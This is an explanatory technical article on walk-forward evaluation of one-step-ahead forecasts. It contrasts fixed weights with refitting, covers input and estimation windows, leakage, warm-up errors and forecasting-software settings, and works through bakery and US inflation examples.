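# Walk-forward evaluation of one-step-ahead forecasts with fixed weights and rolling inputs

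## One-step-ahead forecasts and the terms used to test them

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in time order, such as a country's monthly inflation rate, a shop's daily sales, or the noon temperature at a weather station. Time-series forecasting estimates later values of the series from earlier ones. Statisticians and econometricians developed most of the older methods. Machine-learning researchers have since entered the field, helped by the large collections of series now available for training.

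Anyone who wants to rely on a forecasting model needs to know how large its errors are likely to be. The usual approach is to test it on past data. The tester picks a date, hides all the data after it, lets the model forecast, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Walk-forward evaluation repeats this at successively later dates. In one common version, the tester trains the model once, before the test starts, and doesn't change it afterward. Each new observation is added to the history the model can use, and the model then forecasts the next one.

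### The forecast and its origin

Write $y_t$ for the value of the series at time $t$. The forecast origin is the last moment whose data a given forecast may use. The horizon, $h$, is the number of steps from the origin to the value being forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, a tutorial for machine-learning practitioners, put the general case in one line:

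$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$$

Here $g$ is the model, $\mathcal{X}_t$ is everything known at the origin $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Statisticians call them parameters or coefficients.

A one-step-ahead forecast is the case $h = 1$. Its symbol is $\hat{y}_{t+1|t}$, where the hat marks an estimate and the vertical bar means "given": the forecast of the value at $t+1$, given everything observed up to $t$. A step can be five minutes or a quarter of a year, depending on the series. Hyndman, in *tsCV*, the manual page for a forecasting function in the R language, defines the forecast error as the actual value minus the forecast, so for one step

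$$e_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - \hat{y}_{t+1|t}$$

and a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Forecast errors are not the same as residuals, which are the model's errors on its own training data. The size of the residuals is a poor guide to the size of true forecast errors, as the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* points out.

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Over ten days, a bakery sells 20, 22, 21, 23, 24, 23, 30, 31, 29 and 32 loaves of rye bread. Days 1 to 6 are for training and days 7 to 10 are for testing.

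### New inputs, new state, new weights

Forecasters often say they "update" a model when new data arrive. This can mean any of three different operations, and a test's results are hard to interpret unless the testers say which one they performed.

Suppose the bakery uses simple exponential smoothing, a method that keeps a running level $\ell_t$ and forecasts that the next value will equal it. After each day the level moves part of the way towards the latest sales figure:

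$$\ell_t = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{y}_{t+1|t} = \ell_t$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the model's weight. Suppose training on days 1 to 6 gave $\alpha = 0.5$. If the level starts at 20 on day 1, it is 23 after day 6, and the forecast for day 7 is 23. The bakery sells 30 loaves that day.

- New inputs: the figure of 30 joins the history that the model can read.
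- New state: the level moves from 23 to 26.5, and 26.5 becomes the forecast for day 8. The weight $\alpha$ is still 0.5.
- New weights: someone estimates $\alpha$ again on days 1 to 7 and perhaps gets a different number. This is refitting, which other writers call retraining, re-estimation or recalibration.

A state is a model's running summary of the past, and it changes with the data while the weights stay fixed. Some models have no state, such as an autoregression, which multiplies the last few observations by learned weights and adds up the results. It needs only new inputs. A recurrent neural network has a state, a list of numbers that it carries from one time step to the next. Hewamalage and colleagues note that feeding it new data means stepping through the whole series to build that state.

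Forecasting software makes the same distinction under various names. tsmodels' *Filtering and Prediction*, the guide to an R package, uses "online filtering" for updating the level, trend and seasonal effects with each observation while the parameters stay fixed. In statsmodels, a Python library, the function that appends new observations keeps the existing parameters unless the user turns on refitting. Hyndsight's *Variations on rolling forecasts*, a blog post with worked code, describes a variant that goes further than refitting by selecting the model again at each step, so that even its form (how many past values it uses, for instance) can change during the test.

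From here on, "adding observed values" covers new inputs and new state, and "refitting" always means new weights.

### Two things called a rolling window

The input window is the stretch of recent observations that a model uses to make one forecast. The estimation window is the span of past data used to fit its weights. Suppose an autoregression takes three days of bakery sales as input and its weights were fitted on days 1 to 6. Its input window is days 4 to 6 at the origin of day 6, and days 7 to 9 at the origin of day 9. The estimation window remains days 1 to 6.

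Writers use "rolling window" for both the input window and the estimation window. MathWorks' instructions for rolling-window analysis have the user re-estimate each model on every window, so the term refers to the estimation window. DevPath's programming lesson *out of sample forecasting and evaluation* describes making one-step-ahead forecasts in a rolling-window fashion without training a new model each time, so there the term refers to the input window. The two procedures can give quite different results on the same data. The terms "input window" and "estimation window" are clearer than "rolling window" alone.

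### Why a random split is wrong for forecasting

Machine learning researchers often test a model by shuffling the examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. K-fold cross-validation repeats the training and testing k times, so that each example is in the test set once.

Doing the same with the bakery's ten days may put days 7 and 9 in the training set and day 8 in the test set. The model then learns from sales of 30 and 29 before predicting the 31 sold on the day between. But the baker had to decide how much dough to make on the evening of day 7, when day 9's sales were unknown. Hewamalage and colleagues describe this as a change of task, from forecasting to filling in missing values. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents an R package for detecting leakage (information that would not have been available at prediction time), gives the general rule that an evaluation is meaningful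 only when the split matches the prediction task. Cutting a series into overlapping input windows before splitting it also puts future values in the training set, as *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains.

Bad splits inflate models' scores by widely varying amounts. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) gives a measured example from outside forecasting proper, a model of how soon programmers remove lines of source code. The score was concordance, roughly the share of pairs that the model ranks in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing. The model scored 0.83 when the lines were split by file and 0.72 when it was tested forward in time. Only part of that gap comes from seeing the future. Lines that a programmer adds together tend to last for similar lengths of time, and a file split puts them in both the training and test data. Keeping such lines together lowered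 the score to about 0.75, so time order accounts for only the last few hundredths.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) isolates the effect of time order more directly. It compares random five-fold cross-validation with walk-forward evaluation. Because walk-forward evaluation trains its early rounds on less data and would score worse for that reason alone, the study adds a shuffled control with the same training-set sizes. On foreign-exchange data, the random and walk-forward scores agreed. This would be expected if past exchange rates barely help predict the next move, since shuffling would then leak little useful information. The risk that shuffling inflates scores grows with the amount of structure that neighbouring observations share.

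There is also an exception for pure autoregressions. Hewamalage and colleagues report theoretical and empirical work by Bergmeir and others in which ordinary k-fold cross-validation gave valid error estimates for these models, provided they captured the patterns in the series well enough to leave no correlation between their errors. If correlation remains, cross-validation underestimates the true error. The exception is useful for short series, where a test in time order would leave very little data for the first rounds of training. It does not extend to exponential smoothing or recurrent networks, which have to go through the series in order. It also assumes that the process generating the data stays the same, so shuffled cross-validation can't show how a model copes when next year differs from last year.

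### One origin or many

A test that keeps the time order can use one forecast origin or several. In a fixed-origin test, the model makes all its forecasts from one date. In a rolling-origin test, the origin moves forward and the model forecasts again from each new date. "Walk-forward evaluation" is another name for rolling-origin evaluation.

Three more definitions make the comparison possible.

- The naive forecast predicts that the next value will equal the last observed one.
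- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more.

Both measures are in the units of the series, here loaves of bread. Comparing accuracy across series requires scaled errors, and judging whether a difference is more than luck requires a significance test. Both topics belong with the scoring of forecasts.

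The table compares the naive forecast with the smoothing model, which has $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. With day 6 as the only origin, both predict 23 loaves for every remaining day.

| Day | Actual sales | Either model, from day 6 only | Naive, one step ahead | Smoothing, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 8 | 31 | 23 | 30 | 26.5 |
| 9 | 29 | 23 | 31 | 28.75 |
| 10 | 32 | 23 | 29 | 28.88 |
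| MAE | | 7.5 | 3.25 | 3.72 |
| RMSE | | 7.58 | 3.97 | 4.45 |

Sales jumped on day 7. In the fixed-origin test, the jump affects all four errors for both models, and the results do not distinguish between them. With four origins, both models recover once the new level is in their inputs, and the naive forecast recovers faster. Four errors are far too few to prefer one model to the other, but the example shows that the extra origins measure how quickly each model adapts to a new level. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2026), the guide to an R package, recommends using several origins because an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one when there is only one origin.

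Forecasting from a single origin also mixes horizons. With twenty test observations, the errors range from one step ahead to twenty steps ahead. Errors usually spread out as the horizon grows, so an average over all of them combines errors with different variances. The textbook section *One-step forecasts on test data* suggests estimating the parameters on the training data only, then computing each forecast from all the data before it, including test data. Every error is then a one-step error, and the forecasts remain fair because the test data are not used to estimate the parameters.

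The choice between a single split and a rolling-origin test can change which model ranks first. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) examines daily forecasts of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, at horizons of one to seven days. The models ranked differently under the two tests, even though both used the last two years of each series for evaluation. The number of origins may not be the only cause, since the rolling test also refitted the models every month, and the single split left the last quarter of the earlier history out of training.

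Hewamalage and colleagues point out that fixed origins are quick and easy to run, and that they suit forecasting competitions, where the organisers can keep the whole test set secret. But they find fixed origins insufficient for most practical purposes, partly because the result may reflect whatever was happening in that one period, such as Christmas sales.

### Judging a model by its sequence of forecasts

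The practice predates its current popularity in machine learning. Hewamalage and colleagues trace an early description of rolling origins to Armstrong and Grohman in 1972. In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), Philip Dawid made one-step-ahead forecasts the basis of a general approach to statistics, which he called prequential, short for "predictive sequential". Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), restate the idea of judging any method of inference by turning it into a forecasting system and seeing how well its successive one-step-ahead forecasts do.

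Under the weak prequential principle, a measure of a forecaster's success should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. For example, if a weather forecaster announces a probability of rain each morning, the score should depend on those announcements and the weather, not on what the forecaster would have announced had the earlier weather been different. Two forecasters who make identical announcements get the same score even if their methods differ, so a tester can compare a neural network, a smoothing formula and a human expert on equal terms.

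Sequential evaluation and cross-validation both avoid the optimistic bias that arises when an observation contributes to its own forecast. Sequential evaluation has the further advantage that no two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast, as the abstract of Dawid's NeurIPS tutorial *Prequential Analysis* explains. Under cross-validation, day 8 helps to predict day 9 in one round and day 9 helps to predict day 8 in another.

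### Tashman's list of choices

The standard inventory of decisions in this kind of test comes from Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*. "Out-of-sample" means on data that the model did not learn from. Researchers had argued at length about error measures, Tashman observed, but had not formally analysed how to run the test itself, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. Three of the choices on the list matter most for one-step-ahead forecasts:

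- a fixed or a rolling origin;
- updating or recalibrating the model's coefficients as the origin moves;
- a fixed or a rolling estimation window.

The list also covers where to split the series, whether to use one test period or several, and whether to test on many series. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that Tashman uses "updating" to mean running the trained model on new data and "recalibrating" to mean refitting it.

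For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, recalibration and multiple test periods. A walk-forward test with fixed weights uses rolling origins and can use multiple test periods, but it does not recalibrate the model. Omitting recalibration is reasonable if the model will also run with fixed weights in live use, because a test with refitting would then measure a different procedure.

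Econometricians sort the same options into three schemes. *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors* (Brooks, Burke and Stanescu, 2016) describes them as constant coefficients, rolling windows of constant size, and recursive forecasting. The constant-coefficient scheme is also called "fixed". For the bakery at the origin of day 9, the schemes differ as follows.

| Scheme | Estimation window at day 9 | Weights during the test |
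|---|---|---|
| Fixed (constant coefficients) | Days 1 to 6 | Unchanged |
| Rolling | Days 4 to 9 | Refitted on a window of constant length |
| Recursive | Days 1 to 9 | Refitted on a growing window |

Brooks and colleagues say that the choice among the three is more often than not entirely arbitrary. They do report that a rolling estimation window may be preferable when the series has structural breaks, meaning sudden lasting changes in its behaviour, and that a recursive one makes sense for small samples because it uses all the available data.

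The word "fixed" can describe the weights, the origin or the length of the estimation window, so readers should check which one a study means. A fixed scheme holds the weights constant and can still forecast from hundreds of origins, whereas a fixed origin means a single starting date. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) contrasts a "fixed" window with an expanding one, while Tashman's list contrasts it with a rolling one.

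## How the evaluation runs when weights stay fixed and observed values are added

Under the fixed scheme, the evaluation runs as a short loop. Let $T$ be the last training observation, with $n$ test observations after it.

1. Choose the model's form and settings, and fit its weights on data up to $T$.
2. Save the weights, $\hat{\theta}$, and switch off training.
3. Run the model through the history up to $T$, so that its inputs and state are current. Set $t = T$.
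4. Forecast the next value, $\hat{y}_{t+1|t} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \hat{\theta})$.
5. Record the forecast and its origin.
6. Reveal $y_{t+1}$ and compute the error.
7. Append $y_{t+1}$ to the history, update the state if the model has one, and increase $t$ by one.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until there are $n$ forecasts.

In a test on past data, the whole series is already available, so only the code keeps $y_{t+1}$ out of its own forecast. Many programs compute all the forecasts in a single call instead of looping over dates, which is fine as long as each forecast depends only on earlier values. To check this, one can change one value late in the test period and rerun the evaluation. The forecasts for that date and all earlier dates should stay exactly the same.

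### What has to stay constant

The choice of inputs, any transformations such as logarithms or differences, and the scaling constants from training must stay fixed along with the weights. MathWorks' *Time Series Forecasting Using Deep Learning*, a worked example for a recurrent network, subtracts the training mean from each value and divides by the training standard deviation for both the training and test data. Scaling with the test period's own mean would make the forecast for its first day depend on all the later days.

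The history, the state and the origin can change, as can anything that a frozen rule computes from data up to the origin. For instance, a model may divide each input window by that window's average. The average changes from day to day, but the rule stays fixed and uses no data from after the origin.

The tester's decisions are also part of the procedure. A tester who looks at the first half of the errors, adds a seasonal term and continues has tested two different models and used test data to choose between them.

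### The loop on inflation data

A notebook in the documentation of statsmodels runs this evaluation on US inflation, with 203 quarterly values from 1959Q1 to 2009Q3. The first 80%, which is 162 quarters, form the training period, so training ends at 1999Q2 and 41 quarters remain for testing. The model is an AR(1), an autoregression that uses only the latest value. Once frozen, it is a single line of arithmetic:

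$$\hat{y}_{t+1|t} = 1.162076 + 0.724242\,y_t$$

The forecast for 1999Q3 is 2.553%, and actual inflation was 3.35%. Adding the actual value to the history gives a forecast for 1999Q4 of $1.162076 + 0.724242 \times 3.35 = 3.588$%.

Two other forecasts for 1999Q4 separate the effects of new inputs and new weights. If the model uses its own forecast of 2.553 as input instead of the observed 3.35, it forecasts 3.011. If it uses 3.35 and is refitted, the intercept becomes 1.171544, the slope becomes 0.723152, and the forecast is 3.594. So the new observation raised the forecast by 0.577, and refitting raised it by a further 0.006. The 0.577 is the fixed slope times the previous error of 0.797. In an AR(1) with fixed weights, every error changes the next forecast by this same fraction of the error.

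The table below shows the first five quarters of the test. The last column gives the forecasts that the same fixed-weight model makes from 1999Q2 alone, using each forecast as if it were an observed value when making the next.

| Quarter | Latest observed value | One-step forecast | Actual | Error | Forecast from 1999Q2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999Q3 | 1.92 | 2.553 | 3.35 | 0.797 | 2.553 |
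| 1999Q4 | 3.35 | 3.588 | 2.85 | −0.738 | 3.011 |
| 2000Q1 | 2.85 | 3.226 | 3.76 | 0.534 | 3.343 |
| 2000Q2 | 3.76 | 3.885 | 4.19 | 0.305 | 3.583 |
| 2000Q3 | 4.19 | 4.197 | 2.77 | −1.427 | 3.757 |

Over the whole test period, the one-step RMSE is 3.29. The error variance estimated in training was 5.05, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.25, so the frozen model's test error was about one and a half times the typical error estimated in training.

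The notebook does not show whether refitting improves the forecasts. It runs the evaluation once with `append` and once with `extend`, and its text describes the forecasts without re-estimation as slightly worse at every horizon. But the RMSEs printed for the two runs are identical: 3.292700 at one step, 3.421808 at two and 3.280012 at three. They match because the `append` loop has refitting turned off and `extend` cannot refit, so both loops use the weights from 1999Q2 throughout. The notebook also gives timings of 1.7 seconds for `append` with refitting and 0.57 seconds for `extend`.

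### Observed values or the model's own predictions

MathWorks calls the loop above open-loop forecasting, because the true value of each step goes into the next forecast. In closed-loop forecasting, the model's own prediction goes in instead, as in the last column of the table. A closed-loop run can continue for any number of steps without new data, but its forecasts soon change very little. The inflation forecasts approach the frozen model's long-run mean, $1.162076 / (1 - 0.724242) = 4.21$, and after three years only about 2% of their original distance from it remains.

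The open-loop run measures the errors of a forecaster who learns each outcome before issuing the next forecast. The closed-loop run measures the accuracy of a whole path of forecasts issued on one day. A bakery needs the open-loop figure to plan the dough it mixes each evening and the closed-loop figure to sign a three-month flour contract. On a chart, sixty monthly one-step forecasts drawn as a continuous line can easily be mistaken for a five-year forecast, although none of them reaches more than a month ahead.

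A test can also use both observed values and the model's own predictions as inputs. Hyndsight gives code for forecasting house sales five months ahead without re-estimating the model. Each month, the code adds one observed value to the data, applies the frozen model, forecasts the next five months and keeps the fifth forecast. Within each five-month forecast, the model uses its earlier predictions as inputs for later months. The statsmodels loop does the same over three quarters.

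Closed-loop forecasts can be less accurate because the network does not receive the true values, as MathWorks notes. In the inflation data, though, the closed-loop forecasts have the smaller average error over the five quarters in the table, 0.59 against 0.76. Over the whole test period, the three-step RMSE is no higher than the one-step RMSE, though the two averages cover slightly different quarters. A likely reason is that inflation became less persistent, so the model with fixed weights reacted too strongly to each surprise. Fitting the same model to all 203 quarters lowers the slope from 0.724 to 0.644.

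### What a new observation changes in each kind of model

The inflation model has no state, so a new observation enters only as an input. Other models absorb the same observation in different places.

| Model | What the new observation changes | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | The last few values, shifted by one step | Coefficients |
| Regression trees on past values | The past values, and so the branch each tree follows | Split points and the value stored in each leaf |
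| Exponential smoothing | The level, and any trend and seasonal terms | Smoothing parameters |
| Kalman filter | The estimated state and its uncertainty | Variances and transition coefficients |
| Recurrent network | The hidden state | All connection weights |
| Transformer | The context, and the attention scores | All learned weights |

A frozen **regression tree** cannot forecast above the largest target in its training data, even when it receives new inputs. It sorts each case by yes-or-no questions about its inputs and predicts the average training target in the leaf where the case lands. In the earlier bakery example, a tree trained on days 1 to 6 could never forecast more than 24 loaves, the largest figure in that period, even though later sales were about 30 and the tree would receive the new figures every day. A tree trained to predict the change from the previous day avoids this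 limit because its forecast adds the predicted change to the latest observed value.

In **exponential smoothing**, the frozen weight $\alpha$ sets how far the level moves after each error. *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series* (O'Hara-Wild, Hyndman and Wang, 2026), the manual of the R package fable, explains that the level never changes when $\alpha = 0$ and behaves like a random walk when $\alpha = 1$, which gives the naive forecast. Training therefore determines how quickly the frozen model can adapt. After a lasting jump in sales, a model with $\alpha = 0.5$ closes 94% of the gap in four days, and a model with $\alpha = 0.1$ closes 34%. If the training period was calm, the estimated $\alpha$ may well be small, and the model will then adapt slowly when the series shifts.

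The **Kalman filter** estimates a hidden state, such as the underlying level of sales, from noisy observations. Like exponential smoothing it moves the state by a share of each forecast error, but it works out that share, called the gain, at every step. For a level that wanders over time, with noise variance $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ and level variance $\sigma^2_\eta$, the filter computes

$$K_t = \frac{P_t}{P_t + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}, \qquad P_{t+1} = (1 - K_t)\,P_t + \sigma^2_\eta$$

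where $P_t$ is the uncertainty about the level before observation $t$ arrives. The weights are the two variances. Set $\sigma^2_\varepsilon = 1$ and $\sigma^2_\eta = 0.5$, and start with no knowledge of the level, so that $P_1$ is very large. The gains are then 1, 0.6, 0.52 and 0.51, and they settle at 0.5. From there on the filter does the same arithmetic as the bakery's smoothing model. The gain changed over those first steps although no weight did, and it depended only on how many observations had arrived.

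With a filter of this kind, one can also trace a revised forecast back to the data that changed it. statsmodels' *Forecasting, updating datasets, and the “news”* splits each change in a forecast into contributions from the newly observed values, again with an AR(1) model of inflation as the first example.

With a recurrent network, the user's code may have to carry the state forward from one forecast to the next. In the MathWorks example, the prediction function returns the new state, and the code has to store it back in the network. If the code omits this step, every forecast starts from the same old state, and the program still runs without an error.

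A **transformer** has no running summary of this sort. It reads a stretch of past values, its context, afresh for each forecast, and a new observation extends the context or pushes out the oldest value. The vocabulary can confuse here, because the "attention weights" of a transformer are scores that it computes from each new context. They change at every step even though the learned weights are frozen. (Whether a pretrained transformer learned its weights from data that include the test period is a separate question.)

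### Why the fitted values of a frozen model are forecasts

Statistical software reports "fitted values" for the data it has processed. In ordinary regression, these are estimates of data points used to fit the line, so they are not forecasts. In a time-series model, the fitted value for time $t$ is $\hat{y}_{t|t-1}$, which the software computes from the observations before $t$.

On the training data, a one-step prediction of $y_t$ is not a fair forecast, because the weights were fitted to $y_t$ and the training values after it. Applying the frozen model to later data avoids this problem, because neither the inputs nor the weights depend on $y_t$ for any $t > T$. Hyndsight's *Out-of-sample one-step forecasts* uses this to run a whole walk-forward test with two function calls, one that fits the model and one that applies it to new data.

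In an example from the statsmodels documentation, an AR(1) without an intercept, fitted to the values 1.2 and 1.5, has a slope of 0.9756 and forecasts 1.4634 for the next year. The actual value is 0.9. After the user appends it without refitting, the software lists the earlier forecast, 1.4634, as the fitted value for that year.

Software labels can obscure which values are genuine forecast errors. In *One-step forecasts on test data*, the accuracy report for a fixed-weight model of Australian spending on eating out is headed "Training set", although every error in it comes from the test period. The values labelled "residuals" are also forecast errors in this case. Testers should exclude smoothed states from the evaluation because a Kalman smoother revises its estimate for each date using later observations. Filtered states don't use later observations.

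### The warm-up problem

Step 3 of the loop, running the frozen model through the training history, is easy to leave out. The text of *One-step forecasts on test data* calls for all the preceding data, but its code passes only the test series to the frozen model, so the model starts the first test month with the right weights but no history.

*Prediction Intervals on Test Set*, a forum thread from 2021, contains an example of the effect. Hyndman fits a model to Australian quarterly beer production up to 2005, applies it to the data from 2006 on, and prints the one-step forecasts. The first four are 438, 386, 405 and 491 megalitres, exactly the production figures from the national statistics office, ABS. Four perfect forecasts in a row are not credible for a model whose typical training error, judging by the width of its prediction intervals, was about 16 megalitres. Probably the model forecasts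 changes from the same quarter of the previous year, and the software fills in the observed values for the first four quarters because the data passed to it contain no previous year for them.

The forecasts are real only from 2007. For that year they are 428, 379, 396 and 482, against actual figures of 427, 383, 394 and 473, which gives a mean absolute error of 4 megalitres. The average over 2006 and 2007 together is 2, because the 2006 errors are spurious zeros. Spurious zeros probably lower the error in the eating-out example too. That model uses monthly and yearly differences, which use up the first 13 of the 61 test values. If the errors for those 13 are close to zero, the reported RMSE of 0.0459 should be about 0.052.

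Other software errs in the opposite direction, starting with a residual that is too large. The statsmodels FAQ page *SARIMAX and ARIMA* simulates a series that starts at around 510 and fits a model of its differences. The first residual is 508 because the model, with no history, forecasts the first value as the average change, 1.77. The next few residuals are mostly between 1 and 2 in size. In *ARIMA(1,1,1) model doesn't seem to discard non-differentiated values after differentiation* (2024), a GitHub bug report about the same behaviour, a reply concedes that such a starting forecast is arbitrary and that its error means little. A tester is much more likely to notice a residual of 508 in the average than four zeros.

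How much history a model needs depends on its type. For models built from past values, seasonal terms and differences, the statsmodels page gives the number of unreliable periods as $(P+D)s + p + d$. Here $p$ and $P$ count the ordinary and seasonal lags, $d$ and $D$ count the ordinary and seasonal differences, and $s$ is the length of the season. The eating-out model has $p = 2$, $d = 1$, $P = 0$, $D = 1$ and $s = 12$, which gives 15 unreliable months. Models that also use past errors have no sharp cut-off. In the page's simulated example, the start-up effect is negligible after about 100 observations and gone after about 160. For exponential smoothing, the starting level keeps a weight of $(1-\alpha)^k$ after $k$ observations. After ten observations, this weight is 0.1% with $\alpha = 0.5$ but still 60% with $\alpha = 0.05$.

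In one example, MathWorks warms up its recurrent network on the first 75 steps of a test sequence before making a forecast. However, the average RMSE of 0.51 it reports over all test sequences includes the opening steps, when the network has received only one or two values.

The safest remedy is to run the frozen model on the whole series and discard the forecasts for the training period, so that every test forecast uses the complete history before it. Hyndsight does this for house sales. Its code fits the model on data to the end of 1989, applies the frozen model to the full series, and keeps the fitted values from 1990 on.

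### Software settings and their names

Few packages describe these operations in the same words, and several of the names suggest the opposite of what the function does.

In statsmodels, `append` runs the filter again over all the data, whereas `extend` processes only the new values and stores results only for them. Without refitting, both give the same forecasts.

forecast (2026), the R package behind most of Hyndman's examples, freezes a model through the argument `model=`. Calling `Arima(x, model=fit)` applies the fitted model to the series `x` without estimating it again. R's built-in `arima` function doesn't work in this way, as Hyndsight warns.

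The package's exponential smoothing function, `ets`, takes the same argument but fixes less of the model. According to the source code, *R/ets.R*, it keeps the smoothing parameters but re-estimates the initial state on whatever data it receives. A monthly seasonal model has at least twelve initial values, one for the level and eleven for the seasonal pattern. If the tester passes only the test series, `ets` fits all of them to the test period, so the forecast for the first test month uses data from later months. Passing the whole series reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a seasonal pattern that updates slowly stays close to its starting values. Setting `use.initial.values=TRUE` prevents the re-estimation, but it makes sense only with the whole series because the stored values describe the start of the training period.

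In fable, Hyndman and colleagues' newer R package, `refit()` applies a frozen model to new data. Despite its name, it re-estimates the coefficients only if the user sets `reestimate=TRUE`. For exponential smoothing, fable's *Refit an ETS model* also lists the argument `reinitialise`, which is on by default and re-estimates the initial state, as `ets` does. For neural networks, fable describes the old weights as the "starting weight vector" when re-estimation is off. It is unclear from this whether training continues from those weights, so a tester should compare the weights before and after the call.

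A more recent function, `stream()`, is the closest match to the loop at the start of this section. The change log from tidyverts, the project that maintains fable, describes it as extending a fitted model with new data without re-estimating the coefficients. The help page in fabletools, fable's companion package, describes it as updating the parameters to suit the new data. The change log is more specific, but the contradiction is another reason to check whether the coefficients change.

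Stigler's *Rolling forecasts* documents `predict_rolling`, a function in the R package tsDyn for models of several series at once. The user supplies a model fitted to the full sample, and the function re-estimates it without the last few observations, ten by default. It then forecasts those observations one at a time, adding each observed value after forecasting it. It refits between forecasts only if the user sets `refit.every`, which the explanatory text on the same page calls `fit.every`.

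The macroeconomic forecasting package macroforecast refits the model at every origin by default instead of keeping the weights fixed, and its documentation calls this the standard walk-forward protocol.

| Function | Weights by default | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| statsmodels `append` | Kept | Refits if `refit=True` |
| statsmodels `extend` | Kept | Has no option to refit |
| forecast `Arima(x, model=fit)` | Kept | Needs the whole series for warm-up |
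| forecast `ets(x, model=fit)` | Kept | Re-estimates the initial state |
| fable `refit()` | Kept for most models | Re-estimates the initial state in exponential smoothing; unclear for neural networks |
| fable `stream()` | Kept, by the change log | Help page describes it differently |
| tsDyn `predict_rolling` | Kept during the test | Fits the model once more before the test starts |
| macroforecast `refit_policy` | Refitted at every origin | Needs a different setting for fixed weights |

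Defaults and bugs change between versions. According to the tidyverts change log, `stream()` used to give wrong results for one class of models without any warning, and `refit()` once applied data transformations twice for exponential smoothing. Printing the weights before and after the test and recomputing one or two forecasts by hand are quick checks that catch most such problems. In the inflation example, each forecast takes one multiplication and one addition.

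## How refitting differs, and when it improves accuracy

With refitting, the evaluation loop also re-estimates the weights, at dates the tester chooses. Many organisations refit whenever new data arrive because they expect newer weights to forecast better. Large studies of retail sales have found that refitting often makes little difference to accuracy, although the series they used were fairly stable.

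### Schedules, windows and partial updates

Refitting requires choosing $r$, the number of new observations between refits. The model gets new weights at every step if $r = 1$, and keeps the same weights throughout if $r$ equals the length of the test, which is the fixed scheme. In a test of 364 days, refitting every 7 days takes 52 training runs, and the weights are 3 days old on average, compared with about half a year without refitting.

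The estimation window is a separate choice and can be expanding (the recursive scheme) or rolling. The length of a rolling window is often arbitrary. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list earlier studies of exchange rates with windows ranging from 42 quarterly to 216 monthly observations. They warn that researchers who try many lengths and report only the best will find forecasting ability too often, while those who try only one may miss ability that exists. They propose running the test at many lengths and comparing the largest or average result with critical values that allow for the search. The same caution applies to picking $r$ after seeing which value scored best.

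A refit can also leave part of the model alone. With exponential smoothing, a forecaster can keep the model's form (whether it has a trend or a seasonal pattern, for instance) and re-estimate only the smoothing parameters. With a neural network, training can start from the current weights and take a few gradient steps, which are small corrections that reduce the error on recent data. For a model with a single weight, $\hat{y}_{t+1|t} = b\,y_t$, one such step is

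$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \eta\, e_{t+1}\, y_t$$

where $e_{t+1}$ is the forecast error and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Suppose $b = 0.8$ and $y_t = 2$, so the forecast is 1.6, and the next value turns out to be 0.8. The error is −0.8, and with $\eta = 0.05$ the slope moves to 0.72. A larger $\eta$ adapts faster but reacts more to noise, much like a shorter estimation window.

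### One trained model or a training procedure

A run with fixed weights measures the errors of one trained model, while a run with refitting measures the average error of a training procedure, which includes the rule for choosing the data, the fitting algorithm and the schedule. In the 364-day test above, each of the 52 models forecasts only one week, and the reported error is an average across all of them.

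Whether a fixed run or a run with refitting is more useful depends on what happens after the test. A bakery that will use exactly the weights it tested needs the fixed run. Many forecasters instead train once more on all the data, including the test period, before they go live, so the live weights are untested. A run with refitting gives indirect evidence about those weights because it shows how models from the same procedure performed soon after training. In a long fixed run, most forecasts are made long after the weights were trained.

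A fixed run shows how accuracy changes as the weights age, which helps in choosing $r$. But in a single run, the weights age as the calendar date advances, so larger errors in a difficult Christmas season can look like an effect of ageing. Repeating the run from several training dates separates the two effects.

### Old weights against noisy ones

Old weights can be wrong because the series has changed, and new weights can be wrong because every estimate contains noise. An AR(1) model without an intercept makes it possible to compare the two errors. Let the series follow $y_t = \varphi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance 1, and let the model forecast with slope $b$. Once the series has settled, the expected squared error of a one-step forecast is

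$$1 + \frac{(b-\varphi)^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

The 1 is unavoidable noise. The fraction is the squared error in the slope multiplied by the variance of the series. If $b$ is a least-squares estimate from $n$ observations and the true slope has stayed the same, the fraction averages about $1/n$. Estimating the slope therefore adds about 1% to the mean squared error with 100 observations and about 2% with 50.

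Suppose the true slope is 0.8 during the 100 training observations and the first 100 test steps, then drops to 0.4 for the last 100 test steps. The table gives the extra mean squared error as a percentage of the unavoidable error. The figures come from the large-sample formulas, and both refitted models get new weights at every step.

| Point in the test | Fixed weights | Expanding window | Rolling window of 50 |
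|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the shift | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 25 steps after | 19% | 17% | 10% |
| 50 steps after | 19% | 16% | 2% |
| 100 steps after | 19% | 13% | 2% |

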